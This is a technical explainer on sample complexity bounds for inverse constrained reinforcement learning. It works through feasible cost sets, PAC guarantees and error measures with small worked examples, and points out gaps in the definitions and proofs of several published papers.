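# Sample complexity bounds for inverse constrained reinforcement learning

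## Constrained decision problems, inverse learning and how samples are counted

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the problem of inferring the constraints an expert follows from the expert's behaviour and goal. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions under uncertainty. ICRL matters most in fields such as robotics and automated driving, where engineers can easily specify the task but not every rule a careful driver follows. Its sample complexity is the amount of data needed to infer the constraints to a stated accuracy, including both observations of the expert and trials in the environment. Sample complexity results for ICRL are recent and still scarce. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) lists the shortage of guarantees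 on recovery accuracy among the weaknesses of existing ICRL methods.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a cartoon. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal across a river. The lower bridge is quicker, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower bridge. The learner's simulator doesn't include the lion, so the learner has to infer from the detour alone that something rules out the lower bridge.

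### Reward, cost and budget

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. The value of a state is the expected discounted total reward of an agent that starts there and follows π:

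V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The action-value Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain or loss from departing from π once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls this bound the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

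Suppose that, in the bridge example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. A route of d steps then has value γ^d, as in the navigation example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Let γ = 0.9, and let the only real choice come at the start, between the lower bridge (2 steps), the upper bridge (3 steps) and a ford further upstream (5 steps). The routes have values of 0.81, 0.729 and about 0.59. Relative to an expert who takes the upper bridge, the lower bridge has an advantage of +0.081 and the ford has one of about −0.139, so the expert is making a mistake if judged by reward alone.

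A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second function, a cost c(s,a) ≥ 0, and a budget b. The agent now looks for the policy that maximises expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most b:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ b

When b = 0, the constraint is hard. Because costs cannot be negative, the agent must have zero probability of taking a costly step. When b > 0, the constraint is soft, and the agent may take costly steps as long as the expected cost stays within the budget.

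If the step towards the lower bridge has a cost of 1, the best policy under b = 0 is to take the upper bridge. Under b = 0.5, it is to choose between the two bridges with a fair coin toss, which has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and earns 0.7695 on average. A CMDP may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, unlike an ordinary MDP, which always has one. Soft constraints suit stochastic environments, where wind might push even a careful agent onto a square with a cost and no policy would satisfy a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical laws are often hard.

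### The inverse problem and why it has many answers

In the forward problem, the agent knows the cost and looks for a policy. In the inverse problem, the learner knows the reward and the budget, observes the expert, and looks for the cost. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal in the CMDP that results from adding it, meaning that the policy earns the most reward possible within the budget.

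The older problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has no cost function and treats the reward as unknown. It is difficult because too many rewards fit the expert's behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Knowing the reward rules out that degenerate answer, but ICRL still allows another, which is forbidding everything the expert did not do.

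One could also run IRL on the bridges and learn a penalty for the lower one. The penalty and the prohibition lead to the same behaviour in the environment where they were learned, but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a shortest-path problem. The short route earns 10, the second-shortest earns 9, and the expert takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the short route reproduces this choice (8.5 against 9). In an environment where the second route earns only 8, an agent with the penalty goes back to the short route, since 8.5 beats 8, while an agent with the prohibition still avoids it. Which behaviour is right depends on what the expert was avoiding, and if it was a lion, the agent should still avoid the short route.

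Even with the reward known, the cost remains ambiguous. In the example of the three routes across the river, suppose the constraint is hard and the expert always uses the upper bridge. A cost of 1 on the step towards the lower bridge explains this, as does a cost of 7 on the same step or a cost on both the lower bridge and the ford. The expert had no reason to use the ford anyway, so the behaviour does not show whether the ford is forbidden. Only routes that would have earned more than the expert's are informative. On their poster for the published version of the paper, Yue, Li and Liu state that a policy that earns the same as the expert or less may or may not violate the constraint. In the 2024 preprint, the claim was that an equally rewarding route must break the constraint if it differs from the expert's. That does not follow, because two routes can both be optimal and the expert may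 have picked one of them.

More data will not settle such questions. Even after watching the expert take the upper bridge a million times, the learner cannot tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 7, so a theorem promising that the estimate approaches the one true cost would be false. The learner can instead estimate the set of all costs that fit, because the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's policy completely determine that set, and it can estimate both. This step was first taken in IRL theory, where *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with recasting the problem as estimating the feasible reward set, which postpones the choice of a single reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from several imperfect demonstrators. For ICRL, Yue and colleagues define a feasible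 cost set and keep it minimal, which removes unnecessary prohibitions like the one on the ford but does not determine the size of the cost.

### From likelihoods to sample counts

Most ICRL algorithms build on the method of Scobee and Sastry, which chooses a single answer. It assumes that the learner has a model of the environment and that the expert is good but noisy, so that the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Forbidding a step removes the trajectories that contain it and spreads their probability over the rest. The algorithm greedily adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the expert did.

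In the bridge example, the model gives the upper bridge a probability of 34% when nothing is forbidden. Forbidding the ford raises this to 48% and forbidding the lower bridge raises it to 53%, so the lower bridge is forbidden first. Forbidding both raises it to 100%. Likelihood alone would always favour the degenerate answer of forbidding every alternative, so the survey by Liu and colleagues adds a penalty on the number of forbidden pairs to the objective.

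Anwar and colleagues turned this into a deep-learning method. Their neural network classifies each state-action pair as allowed or not, and they train it by contrasting the expert's trajectories with those the learner's current policy produces in a simulator. The method needs no explicit transition probabilities and works with continuous states.

In a 2024 preprint, Yue and colleagues wrote that the sample complexity of existing ICRL methods had not been studied theoretically, and they provided such a study. Yue, Li and Liu (2025) published the work under the same title at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) had already given guarantees on the performance and safety of the learned policy, even for a suboptimal expert. Those guarantees do not bound the error in the learned cost, because a policy can be safe and effective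 even when the cost behind it is wrong. In a companion paper, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that ICRL nests three optimisation problems, and consider correcting the reward instead.

### Probably approximately correct

The guarantees in this literature have a standard form, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its output is within ε of the truth. Both numbers are for the user to choose. The accuracy ε is there because a finite sample never pins down a probability exactly, and the failure probability δ because any sample might be a freak. (Yue and colleagues write the budget as a variant of the letter ε. Here it is always b.)

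The tool that turns ε and δ into a number of samples is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent observations between 0 and 1 with true mean p, and let p̂ be their average. Then

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For example, 738 flips are enough to learn a coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with at most a 5% risk of failure. Halving the error to 0.025 takes 2,952 flips, four times as many. Keeping the error at 0.05 and cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.5%, takes 1,199. Nearly every bound in the field has this shape, with 1/ε² in front and δ inside a logarithm, so the number of samples grows much faster as ε shrinks than as δ does.

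Two extensions explain much of the rest of the bounds. The first is for observations that range over an interval of length R instead of 1, which multiplies the required n by R². Discounted totals range up to 1/(1−γ), so estimating one directly at γ = 0.9 to the same absolute accuracy would take a hundred times as many observations as the coin. The second is for making many estimates at once. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 pairs. If the learner must estimate one probability for each pair, with all 400 correct together, it can allot each estimate a failure risk of δ/400. This raises the requirement from 738 to 1,937 observations per pair, or 774,800 in all. The total grows almost linearly with the number of pairs, mainly because the learner has to sample each one.

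Hoeffding's inequality also requires n to be fixed in advance. A learner that repeatedly checks its error and stops once the error is small enough needs an interval that holds for every n simultaneously. Yue and colleagues obtain one in the preprint by including an extra factor of n² inside the logarithm.

All of these are upper bounds, meaning that some method succeeds with at most that many samples. A lower bound means that no method can succeed on all problems with fewer. For the coin, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, because no method can reliably tell a fair coin from one biased by ε with fewer than about 1/ε² flips. Theorists write O(·) for upper bounds and Ω(·) for lower bounds, ignoring constant factors, and Õ(·) for upper bounds that also ignore logarithmic factors.

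*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for the forward problem. Its algorithm needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes of H steps each to find a policy that is within ε of optimal and exceeds the budget by at most ε. The lower bound for unconstrained problems is Ω(SAH³/ε²), so the constraint adds essentially nothing to the number of episodes needed when small violations are tolerated. Two upper bounds could not establish this, because a larger upper bound may reflect a harder problem or just a looser analysis. The 2024 preprint on ICRL leaves lower bounds to future work.

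### What counts as a sample, and who chooses it

An ICRL learner collects two kinds of data. An environment transition is a next state s′ drawn from P(·|s,a), and the learner uses many of them to estimate P. An expert observation is an action drawn from the expert's policy in some state. Transitions from a simulator are easier to collect than observations of a human expert, such as a surgeon, who can only work limited hours. The two kinds of data also differ in how much each sample reveals. If the learner knows that the expert never randomises, one observation per state reveals the policy there exactly. If the expert does randomise, the learner has to estimate the action probabilities from repeated observations.

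Yue and colleagues nevertheless count both with a single n. In their setting, each visit to a state yields a next state and an expert action. The preprint even uses one symbol, N(s,a), in its estimates of the transitions and of the expert's policy. Taken literally, the policy estimate would record how often the learner chose a, so it makes more sense to read the symbol as two separate counters.

Sample complexity bounds also depend on how the learner gets its data. The most favorable assumption is a generative model, a simulator that returns an independent next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With trajectory access, the learner has to begin at a start state and act to reach the states it wants to observe. If only one run in a hundred reaches some part of the environment, 738 observations there take about 73,800 runs. On a real system, those runs may also violate the constraint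 the learner is trying to find. Trajectory access need not require more samples overall, though. For policies that must never exceed the budget, Liu and colleagues use it to match the order of the known lower bound for a generative model, but this takes a more sophisticated algorithm that plans which states to visit.

In the third arrangement, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot request more transitions or expert actions. *Offline Inverse RL* presents this as the realistic case because a learner can seldom query an expert at will. Learning then depends on which states and actions the data covers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the main existing method for offline ICRL needs a second dataset besides the expert's, from policies that may have violated the constraint, and that such data can be hard or dangerous to collect. In the river example, the expert's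 data contains no step onto the lower bridge, so the learner needs another source even to find out that this bridge is quicker.

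## Defining the set of costs that explain the expert

Regardless of how the learner collects its samples, it uses them to estimate the set of cost functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Bounding the error in that estimate requires an exact description of the set. This section uses the description from Yue and colleagues, as restated in their companion paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

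### Comparing each action with the expert's

The description relies on two advantages, both relative to the expert's policy. The reward advantage A_r(s,a) is the ordinary advantage, and the cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the same quantity with cost in place of reward. The reward advantage depends only on the known reward, the dynamics and the expert's policy, whereas the cost advantage also depends on which cost function one is testing. A cost function c, with values between 0 and some maximum C_max, belongs to the feasible cost set if every state-action pair meets the condition that applies to it:

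- if the expert sometimes takes a in s, then A_c(s,a) = 0;
- if the expert never takes a in s and A_r(s,a) > 0, then A_c(s,a) > 0;
- if the expert never takes a in s and A_r(s,a) ≤ 0, then A_c(s,a) ≤ 0.

An action with a positive reward advantage is tempting, and if an optimal expert still passes it up, the constraint must be the reason.

The condition on the remaining actions expresses minimality. It prevents actions that the expert had no reason to take, such as using the ford in the river example, from having a higher cost than the expert's own action. In the ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues leave minimality out of the definition and require only that the expert's policy be optimal. A cost on the ford is feasible under that definition but violates the last condition, so the three conditions are correct only if the definition also includes minimality.

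Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, use the larger set instead. Their algorithm collects varied constraints that all reproduce the expert's behaviour and lets the people deploying the system choose among them. They object that a learner that found the minimal constraint would have no guarantee that the expert was following it, and that finding it is intractable in continuous state spaces. The first objection also applies to the theory here, because minimality is a convention and not something the learner learns about the expert. If the ford really is off limits, every cost function in the minimal set is wrong about the ford, however much data the learner has.

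The conditions also assume that either the constraint is hard, or it is soft and the expert's policy is deterministic. They can fail when the constraint is soft and the expert randomizes, as in the coin toss between the two bridges, which was the best policy under a budget of 0.5. Relative to that policy, the lower bridge has a cost advantage of +0.5 and the upper bridge one of −0.5. The expert uses both bridges, so the conditions require both advantages to be zero, and the true cost function violates them. Hard constraints avoid this problem because everything the expert does must have zero cost.

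### A detour, a shortcut and a wait

A smaller example, this time with uncertain dynamics, makes the conditions easy to check. An agent starts in state s₀ and gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal, with γ = 0.9. It can do three things in s₀. The detour leads to a halfway state, from which the agent reaches the goal on the next step. The shortcut leads straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, and otherwise into a dead end, where the run ends with nothing. Waiting leaves the agent in s₀ for another step. The expert always takes the detour. (The reward here depends on where the agent lands, a slight extension of r(s,a) that lets the learner know the reward without knowing p.)

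For p = 0.05, the values are as follows, assuming that the agent follows the expert after its first action.

| Action in s₀ | Value | Reward advantage | Cost under a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (the expert's choice) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | +0.05 | any value above 0, up to C_max |
| Wait | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 | −0.09 | 0 |

Only the shortcut must carry a cost. An expert who cared only about reward would take it despite the 5% risk, because 0.95 now is better than 0.90. Waiting just delays the reward, so the expert's choice never to wait doesn't suggest that waiting is forbidden. The agent has no choice in any other state.

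### From conditions to a formula

The three conditions test one cost function at a time. An error analysis needs a formula that generates every cost function in the set, to show how a change in the dynamics or in the expert's policy changes the costs.

Let V(s) be the expert's expected discounted cost starting from s. An agent that takes a in s and then follows the expert pays c(s,a) immediately and, on average, γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) afterwards, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The cost advantage is the difference between this total and V(s):

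A_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

Solving for the cost gives

c(s,a) = A_c(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

So far this is true of any cost function, feasible or not. The three conditions come in through A_c, which has to be positive where A_r is positive, zero on the expert's own actions, and zero or negative where A_r is negative. One can therefore write A_c(s,a) as A_r(s,a) multiplied by a number ζ(s,a) that is never negative. Substituting this gives the explicit form in Yue and colleagues:

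c = A_r·ζ + (E − γP)V

Here A_r, ζ and c each have one entry for every state-action pair, and the product A_r·ζ is entrywise. V has one entry per state. The operator E copies V(s) to every action available in s, so that the dimensions match, and P replaces V by its average over the next state. The number ζ(s,a) is the amount of extra cost per unit of extra reward. If the detour has a cost of 0 and the shortcut has a cost of 1, then ζ = 20 for the shortcut, because 0.05 × 20 = 1.

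The second term is easier to understand if one adds it up along a trajectory. Each step contributes V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁), discounted by γᵗ, and all the intermediate values cancel:

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀)

The term thus adds the same amount, V(s₀), to the total cost of every policy that starts in s₀. This is called potential shaping. Adding such a term to a reward never changes which policies are optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this 1999 result as one reason IRL cannot recover a unique reward.

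Costs behave differently because the agent has to compare its total cost with a fixed budget. Adding 1 to every policy's total cost preserves their ranking but may put all of them over budget. V must therefore stay within the expert's budget, which is zero under a hard constraint and b under a soft one, even though the formula seems to allow any V.

The range of ζ also needs correcting, because the ICLR version allows any non-negative function. If ζ and V are both zero everywhere, then c = 0, so the shortcut has no cost and the expert should have taken it. For the formula to agree with the three conditions, ζ must be strictly positive wherever the reward advantage is positive, but it may be zero elsewhere. (The two forms also differ slightly at ties, where an alternative earns exactly what the expert earns.) Finally, ζ and V must keep every cost between 0 and C_max.

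### Hard constraints and the pattern of signs

With a budget of zero, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose the expert's policy costs nothing from any state. Then V = 0, the shaping term disappears, and c = A_r·ζ. There are three possibilities for each pair:

- Where A_r > 0, the cost can be any number above 0 and up to C_max, since ζ can be whatever produces it.
- Where A_r < 0, the product A_r·ζ cannot be positive and the cost cannot be negative, so both are zero.
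- Where A_r = 0, the cost is zero whatever ζ is.

The feasible cost set therefore depends only on which reward advantages are positive. How large they are makes no difference.

One can check without the formula that costs on exactly the tempting actions are necessary and sufficient to make the expert optimal. If a tempting action had no cost, an agent could take it once, return to the expert's policy, and earn more reward at no cost, so the expert would not be optimal. Costs on these actions are also enough, because a standard identity expresses the difference in reward between any policy and the expert's as a nonnegatively weighted sum of the reward advantages of the actions the policy takes. A policy that avoids all tempting actions has no positive terms in that sum, so it cannot earn more than the expert.

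In the running example, the shortcut's reward advantage is (1 − p) − 0.9 = 0.1 − p, and every p below 0.1 gives the same feasible cost set. If the true p is 0.05, a learner that estimates 0.02 underestimates the shortcut's risk by more than half but still recovers the set exactly. A learner that estimates 0.11, an error only twice as large, concludes that the shortcut was never worth taking and that nothing needs a cost, so it misses the constraint entirely.

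The assumption that the expert's policy incurs no cost from *any* state is stronger than it looks, since it covers states the expert never enters. Suppose the only cost is for being in the dead end. Taking the shortcut has no cost of its own, but it has a 5% chance of leading to the dead end, so a budget of zero rules it out. This cost function therefore explains the detour for an agent that starts in s₀. The sign pattern still excludes it, because the expert's policy would incur a cost if it started in the dead end, and puts the cost on the shortcut instead.

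If someone repairs the shortcut so that p = 0, the agent is allowed to use it if the cost is on the dead end, but not if the cost is on the shortcut itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) reports a more general result, supported by a theoretical argument and experiments. It finds that constraint inference recovers the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure (the backward reachable tube), rather than the failures themselves. That set depends on the dynamics, so a constraint learned on one system can be wrong for another even if the same things are dangerous in both.

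### Soft constraints and the price of a cost

When the budget b is positive and a tempting action is available in a state the expert visits, the expert must be using its entire budget. Otherwise it could take the tempting action with some small probability, stay within the budget and earn more reward. Yue and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs, but b appears neither in the three conditions nor in the explicit formula. Suppose that b = 1 and the only cost is 0.5 on the shortcut. All three conditions hold, but the shortcut is within the budget, so the expert's detour is not optimal. We must also require that the expert's expected cost from the start equals b. This also fixes the overall scale of the costs, since doubling all of them would put the expert over budget.

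This requirement is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the expert is deterministic. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so for a given cost function the budget would have to equal one of finitely many possible expected costs. In an appendix on soft constraints, Yue and colleagues describe a grid in which the short path costs 1.25 times the budget and the expert always takes a longer path that costs nothing. An agent that took the short path with probability 0.8 would have an expected cost exactly equal to the budget and earn more reward than the expert. The expert in their example is therefore optimal only among deterministic policies, which is not how they define optimality.

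Even with the budget fully spent, the signs may not be enough. The way to find out is through duality, which replaces the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. The agent then maximises reward minus λ times cost, with no budget. Both Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Paternain and co-authors, by which the constrained problem and its priced version have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy spends strictly less than the budget. An expert who spends the whole budget is therefore optimal if, at some price, no single departure from its policy is worthwhile:

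A_r(s,a) − λ·A_c(s,a) ≤ 0 for every state s and action a

In the states that the expert visits, the condition is also necessary. A single λ has to work for all pairs at once. An action that earns more reward than the expert's sets a lower bound on λ, because λ must be high enough to cancel the extra reward. An action with both lower reward and lower cost than the expert's sets an upper bound, because if λ is too high, the saving in cost outweighs the lost reward. The sign conditions do not compare these two bounds.

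They fail even in a problem with two decisions. The agent starts in state x or state y, each with probability 1/2, makes one choice, and the run ends.

| Start | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Expert's | 0 | 0 |
| x | Alternative | 1 | 0.1 |
| y | Expert's | 0.1 | 10 |
| y | Alternative | 0 | 0 |

The expert has an expected reward of 0.05 and an expected cost of 5, which equals the budget. In x, the alternative has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +0.1. In y, it has a reward advantage of −0.1 and a cost advantage of −10. These advantages have the signs that the three conditions require. Taking the alternative only in x raises the expected cost to 5.05, which is over budget, and taking it only in y lowers the reward. But an agent that takes it in both has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.05. No multiplier λ makes the expert optimal, because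 x requires λ ≥ 10 and y requires λ ≤ 0.01. The cost function therefore satisfies the three conditions even though the expert is far from optimal under it.

The same thing happens in the running example, with less extreme numbers. Let b = 1, and let the first step of the detour cost 1, waiting cost 0 and the shortcut cost 1.01. The cost advantage is +0.01 for the shortcut and −0.1 for waiting, so the signs are again correct. Suppose an agent in s₀ takes the shortcut with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise waits. The waiting lowers its expected discounted cost to exactly 1, and it earns about 0.941, compared with the expert's 0.9. The sign conditions only require the shortcut to cost more than 1, but for the detour to be optimal, the shortcut must cost at least 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, so that it offers no more reward per unit of cost than the detour.

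The explicit formula makes the missing condition easy to state. Replacing A_c by A_r·ζ turns the inequality into A_r·(1 − λζ) ≤ 0. Where A_r is positive, ζ must be at least 1/λ, and where A_r is negative, ζ must be at most 1/λ. A suitable price exists only if

the smallest ζ where A_r > 0 is at least the largest ζ where A_r < 0.

In the two-decision problem the values are 0.1 and 100, and in the running example they are 0.2 and about 1.11, so neither example satisfies the condition. Under a hard constraint the condition always holds. No action can cost less than the expert's zero, so λ has no upper limit and any sufficiently large λ works.

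For soft constraints, the published conditions allow some cost functions under which the expert would be making a mistake, so an estimate can converge to the set they define and still include some of those functions. Adding the missing conditions corrects the definition but makes the set harder to estimate, because it no longer depends only on signs. In the running example, the lowest feasible cost for the shortcut is (1 − p)/0.9, which varies with p. A learner that estimates p as 0.02 instead of 0.05 would put that minimum at about 1.089 instead of 1.056, whereas the same error does no harm under a hard constraint.

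## Deciding what counts as an accurate estimate

A learner might estimate the shortcut's lowest feasible cost as 1.089 instead of 1.056. Whether this error matters depends on how people will use the estimated costs, so a theorem that n samples give accuracy ε is meaningful only once we define what ε measures. That definition also affects n. At γ = 0.99, two natural measures of error can differ by a factor of 100 for the same estimate, which means a factor of 10,000 in the number of samples.

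### Two ways for a set to be wrong

In their 2024 preprint, Yue and colleagues require an estimated set of costs to be complete and accurate simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is complete if every cost in the true feasible set has an estimated cost within ε of it, and accurate if every estimated cost has a true one within ε of it.

Suppose that only one action's cost is unknown and that the true set contains just the numbers 2 and 8.

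| Estimated set | Completeness error | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 7} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 6 | 0 |
| {2, 8, 20} | 0 | 12 |

The second estimate is perfectly accurate but leaves out the 8, which may be the cost the expert was avoiding. The third leaves nothing out, but it also includes a 20, which does not account for the expert's behavior. Without the accuracy condition, a learner could succeed by returning every conceivable cost.

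The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two errors, so it is 1, 6 and 12 for the three estimates. For a true set C, an estimated set Ĉ and a distance d between single costs, it is

d_H(C, Ĉ) = max{ sup over c in C of inf over ĉ in Ĉ of d(c,ĉ), sup over ĉ in Ĉ of inf over c in C of d(c,ĉ) }

where sup and inf mean the largest and smallest values, including values that a set approaches without reaching.

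The definition requires each cost to be close to some cost in the other set, not to all of them. One lemma in the preprint wrongly bounds the difference for "any pair of cost functions" from the two sets. Even if a learner recovers {2, 8} exactly, the true cost 2 and the estimated cost 8 differ by 6. The preprint's proof establishes only that a close match exists.

Under a hard constraint, the Hausdorff distance (with d the largest difference in cost at any pair) is either 0 or C_max, because the feasible set depends only on the signs of the reward advantages. In the running example, the true set allows any cost on the shortcut above 0 and up to C_max, but the learner that estimates p as 0.11 ends up with a set that contains only 0. The accuracy error is zero, because the true set contains costs arbitrarily close to 0, while the completeness error is C_max. If the true p were 0.11 and the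 estimate 0.05, the accuracy error would be C_max and the completeness error zero. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the task no harder, since any ε below C_max already requires every sign to be right.

A tiny error in the dynamics can therefore also move the set as far as possible, for instance when p is 0.099 and the estimate is 0.101. By contrast, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that similar problems have similar feasible reward sets, as long as the only restriction on rewards is that they lie between −1 and 1. Under further restrictions, feasible reward sets can also change abruptly. For example, if the reward may depend only on the state, some problems with almost identical dynamics have sets at least 1 apart.

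### Three distances between costs

The Hausdorff distance needs a distance d between two single cost functions, and there are three main candidates.

The simplest measure of error is the largest difference |c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)| at any state-action pair. The second, which the preprint's criterion uses, is the difference between the expected discounted costs, under c and ĉ, of taking a in s and then following some policy. The criterion's completeness condition applies to policies that are optimal under the true cost, and its accuracy condition applies to policies that are optimal in the estimated problem. Both conditions evaluate the policies in the true environment. The third measure adds up the differences along a run from the start state, weighting each pair by how often a policy visits it, and uses the policy with the largest total.

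The three cases below all have an error of 0.1 in the cost of some step, with γ = 0.9.

| Where the error is | Largest difference | Long-run cost, worst pair | Weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at the start, after which the run ends | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Every step of an endless run, always too high | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| The final step in a state that no policy enters with probability above 0.001, one step from the start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00009 |

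The second row shows the conversion from the first measure to the second at its worst. If no single cost is off by more than ε, the long-run cost is off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

The long-run error reaches this limit only if the error at every step is as large as possible and has the same sign. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and an error on a step that the agent takes only once does not accumulate. A worst-case guarantee must hold even when neither of these applies, so to keep the long-run error within ε, the learner has to estimate each cost to within (1−γ)ε. Because the number of samples grows as the inverse square of the allowed error, this multiplies it by 1/(1−γ)².

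In the ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues bound the Hausdorff distance in terms of single costs, but their algorithm divides that bound by 1−γ before comparing it with the target accuracy, so their ε is an error in long-run cost. The sample bound for costs grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶, but it would grow as 1/(1−γ)⁴ if ε referred to the Hausdorff distance itself.

A bound on the error in long-run cost at every state-action pair also bounds the largest difference between c and ĉ, to within a factor of 2. A single cost is the long-run cost from (s,a) minus γ times the expected long-run cost from the next state. So if c and ĉ give long-run costs within ε of each other at every pair, for the same policy, then the single costs differ by at most (1+γ)ε, which is less than 2ε.

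### States that the learner can hardly reach

A learner with trajectory access can't guarantee accuracy under either of these measures if some states are almost impossible to enter, because it has to reach a state to see where an action leads from there. Such states can always be made rarer without changing S, A or γ, so no bound in terms of those numbers can hold for every problem. Metelli and colleagues give this as the reason guarantees for rewards have to be weaker without a generative model.

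Weighting errors by visits solves the problem because states that the learner can hardly reach are also ones that later policies will hardly reach. In the third row of the table, the cost is just as wrong as in the others, but the error gets very little weight. Metelli and colleagues suggest the corresponding measure for rewards, which is the expected difference under whichever policy makes it largest. Using the worst policy is important because weighting by the expert's own visits would ignore errors on exactly the actions that the expert avoided.

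The preprint on costs is less careful about the difference. One of its lemmas bounds the long-run error at the worst state-action pair by a sum of errors, weighted by how often each pair is visited from the start distribution. This bound fails if some state cannot be reached, because an error there counts in the maximum but not in the sum. A corollary in the appendix instead takes the maximum over all possible start distributions, which makes the inequality correct but gives unreachable states their full weight again. The weighting helps only if the criterion is weakened to cover just the costs of runs from the actual start distribution.

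### One cost or all of them at once

A guarantee can cover one reference cost or the whole true set of costs. For one reference cost c, fixed before data collection, the estimated set contains a cost close to c with probability at least 1 − δ. For the whole set, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cost in the true set has a close estimate in the same experiment. The first guarantee does not imply the second. If the true set had 100 costs and each independently had a 95% chance of a close estimate, the chance that all 100 had one would be only about 0.6%.

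Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner observes it 100 times. To estimate the long-run cost, the learner needs the average of V over the next state, where V is the expert's long-run cost. If V equals 1 on 50 of those states, chosen before sampling, and 0 on the rest, the estimated average is typically within about 0.05 of the true value, 0.5. But the sample will miss about 37 of the 100 states. For a V that equals 1 on exactly those missed states and 0 elsewhere, the true average is about 0.37 and the estimate is 0. If the set contains a cost for every such V, then whatever sample the learner draws, one of those costs will have a V that equals 1 on exactly the states the sample missed.

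Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a value function V chosen in advance. Metelli and colleagues note that earlier work on rewards compared sets through a reference pair, while their own work uses the Hausdorff distance and so has to control the error in the entire distribution of next states. This can add a factor of S to the sample complexity. The ICRL preprint's criterion covers every cost in the set, but its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single fixed V. For soft constraints, the proof therefore supports a guarantee for a reference cost but not the stronger guarantee in the definition. This objection largely doesn't apply to hard constraints, because V is zero for every feasible cost. The only value function left to estimate is that of the known reward under the expert's policy, which is the same for the whole set.

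### How the measures rank for rewards

For rewards, Metelli and colleagues determine which accuracy guarantees imply which others. They consider undiscounted problems that end after H steps, so H takes the place of the effective horizon. Their three measures of error are the largest difference in reward at any state, action and step; the largest difference in optimal action-values; and the value lost, under the true reward, by a policy that is optimal for the estimated reward.

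| An error of at most ε in | guarantees an error of at most | in |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hε | optimal action-values |
| Reward | 2Hε | value lost |
| Optimal action-values | 2Hε | value lost |

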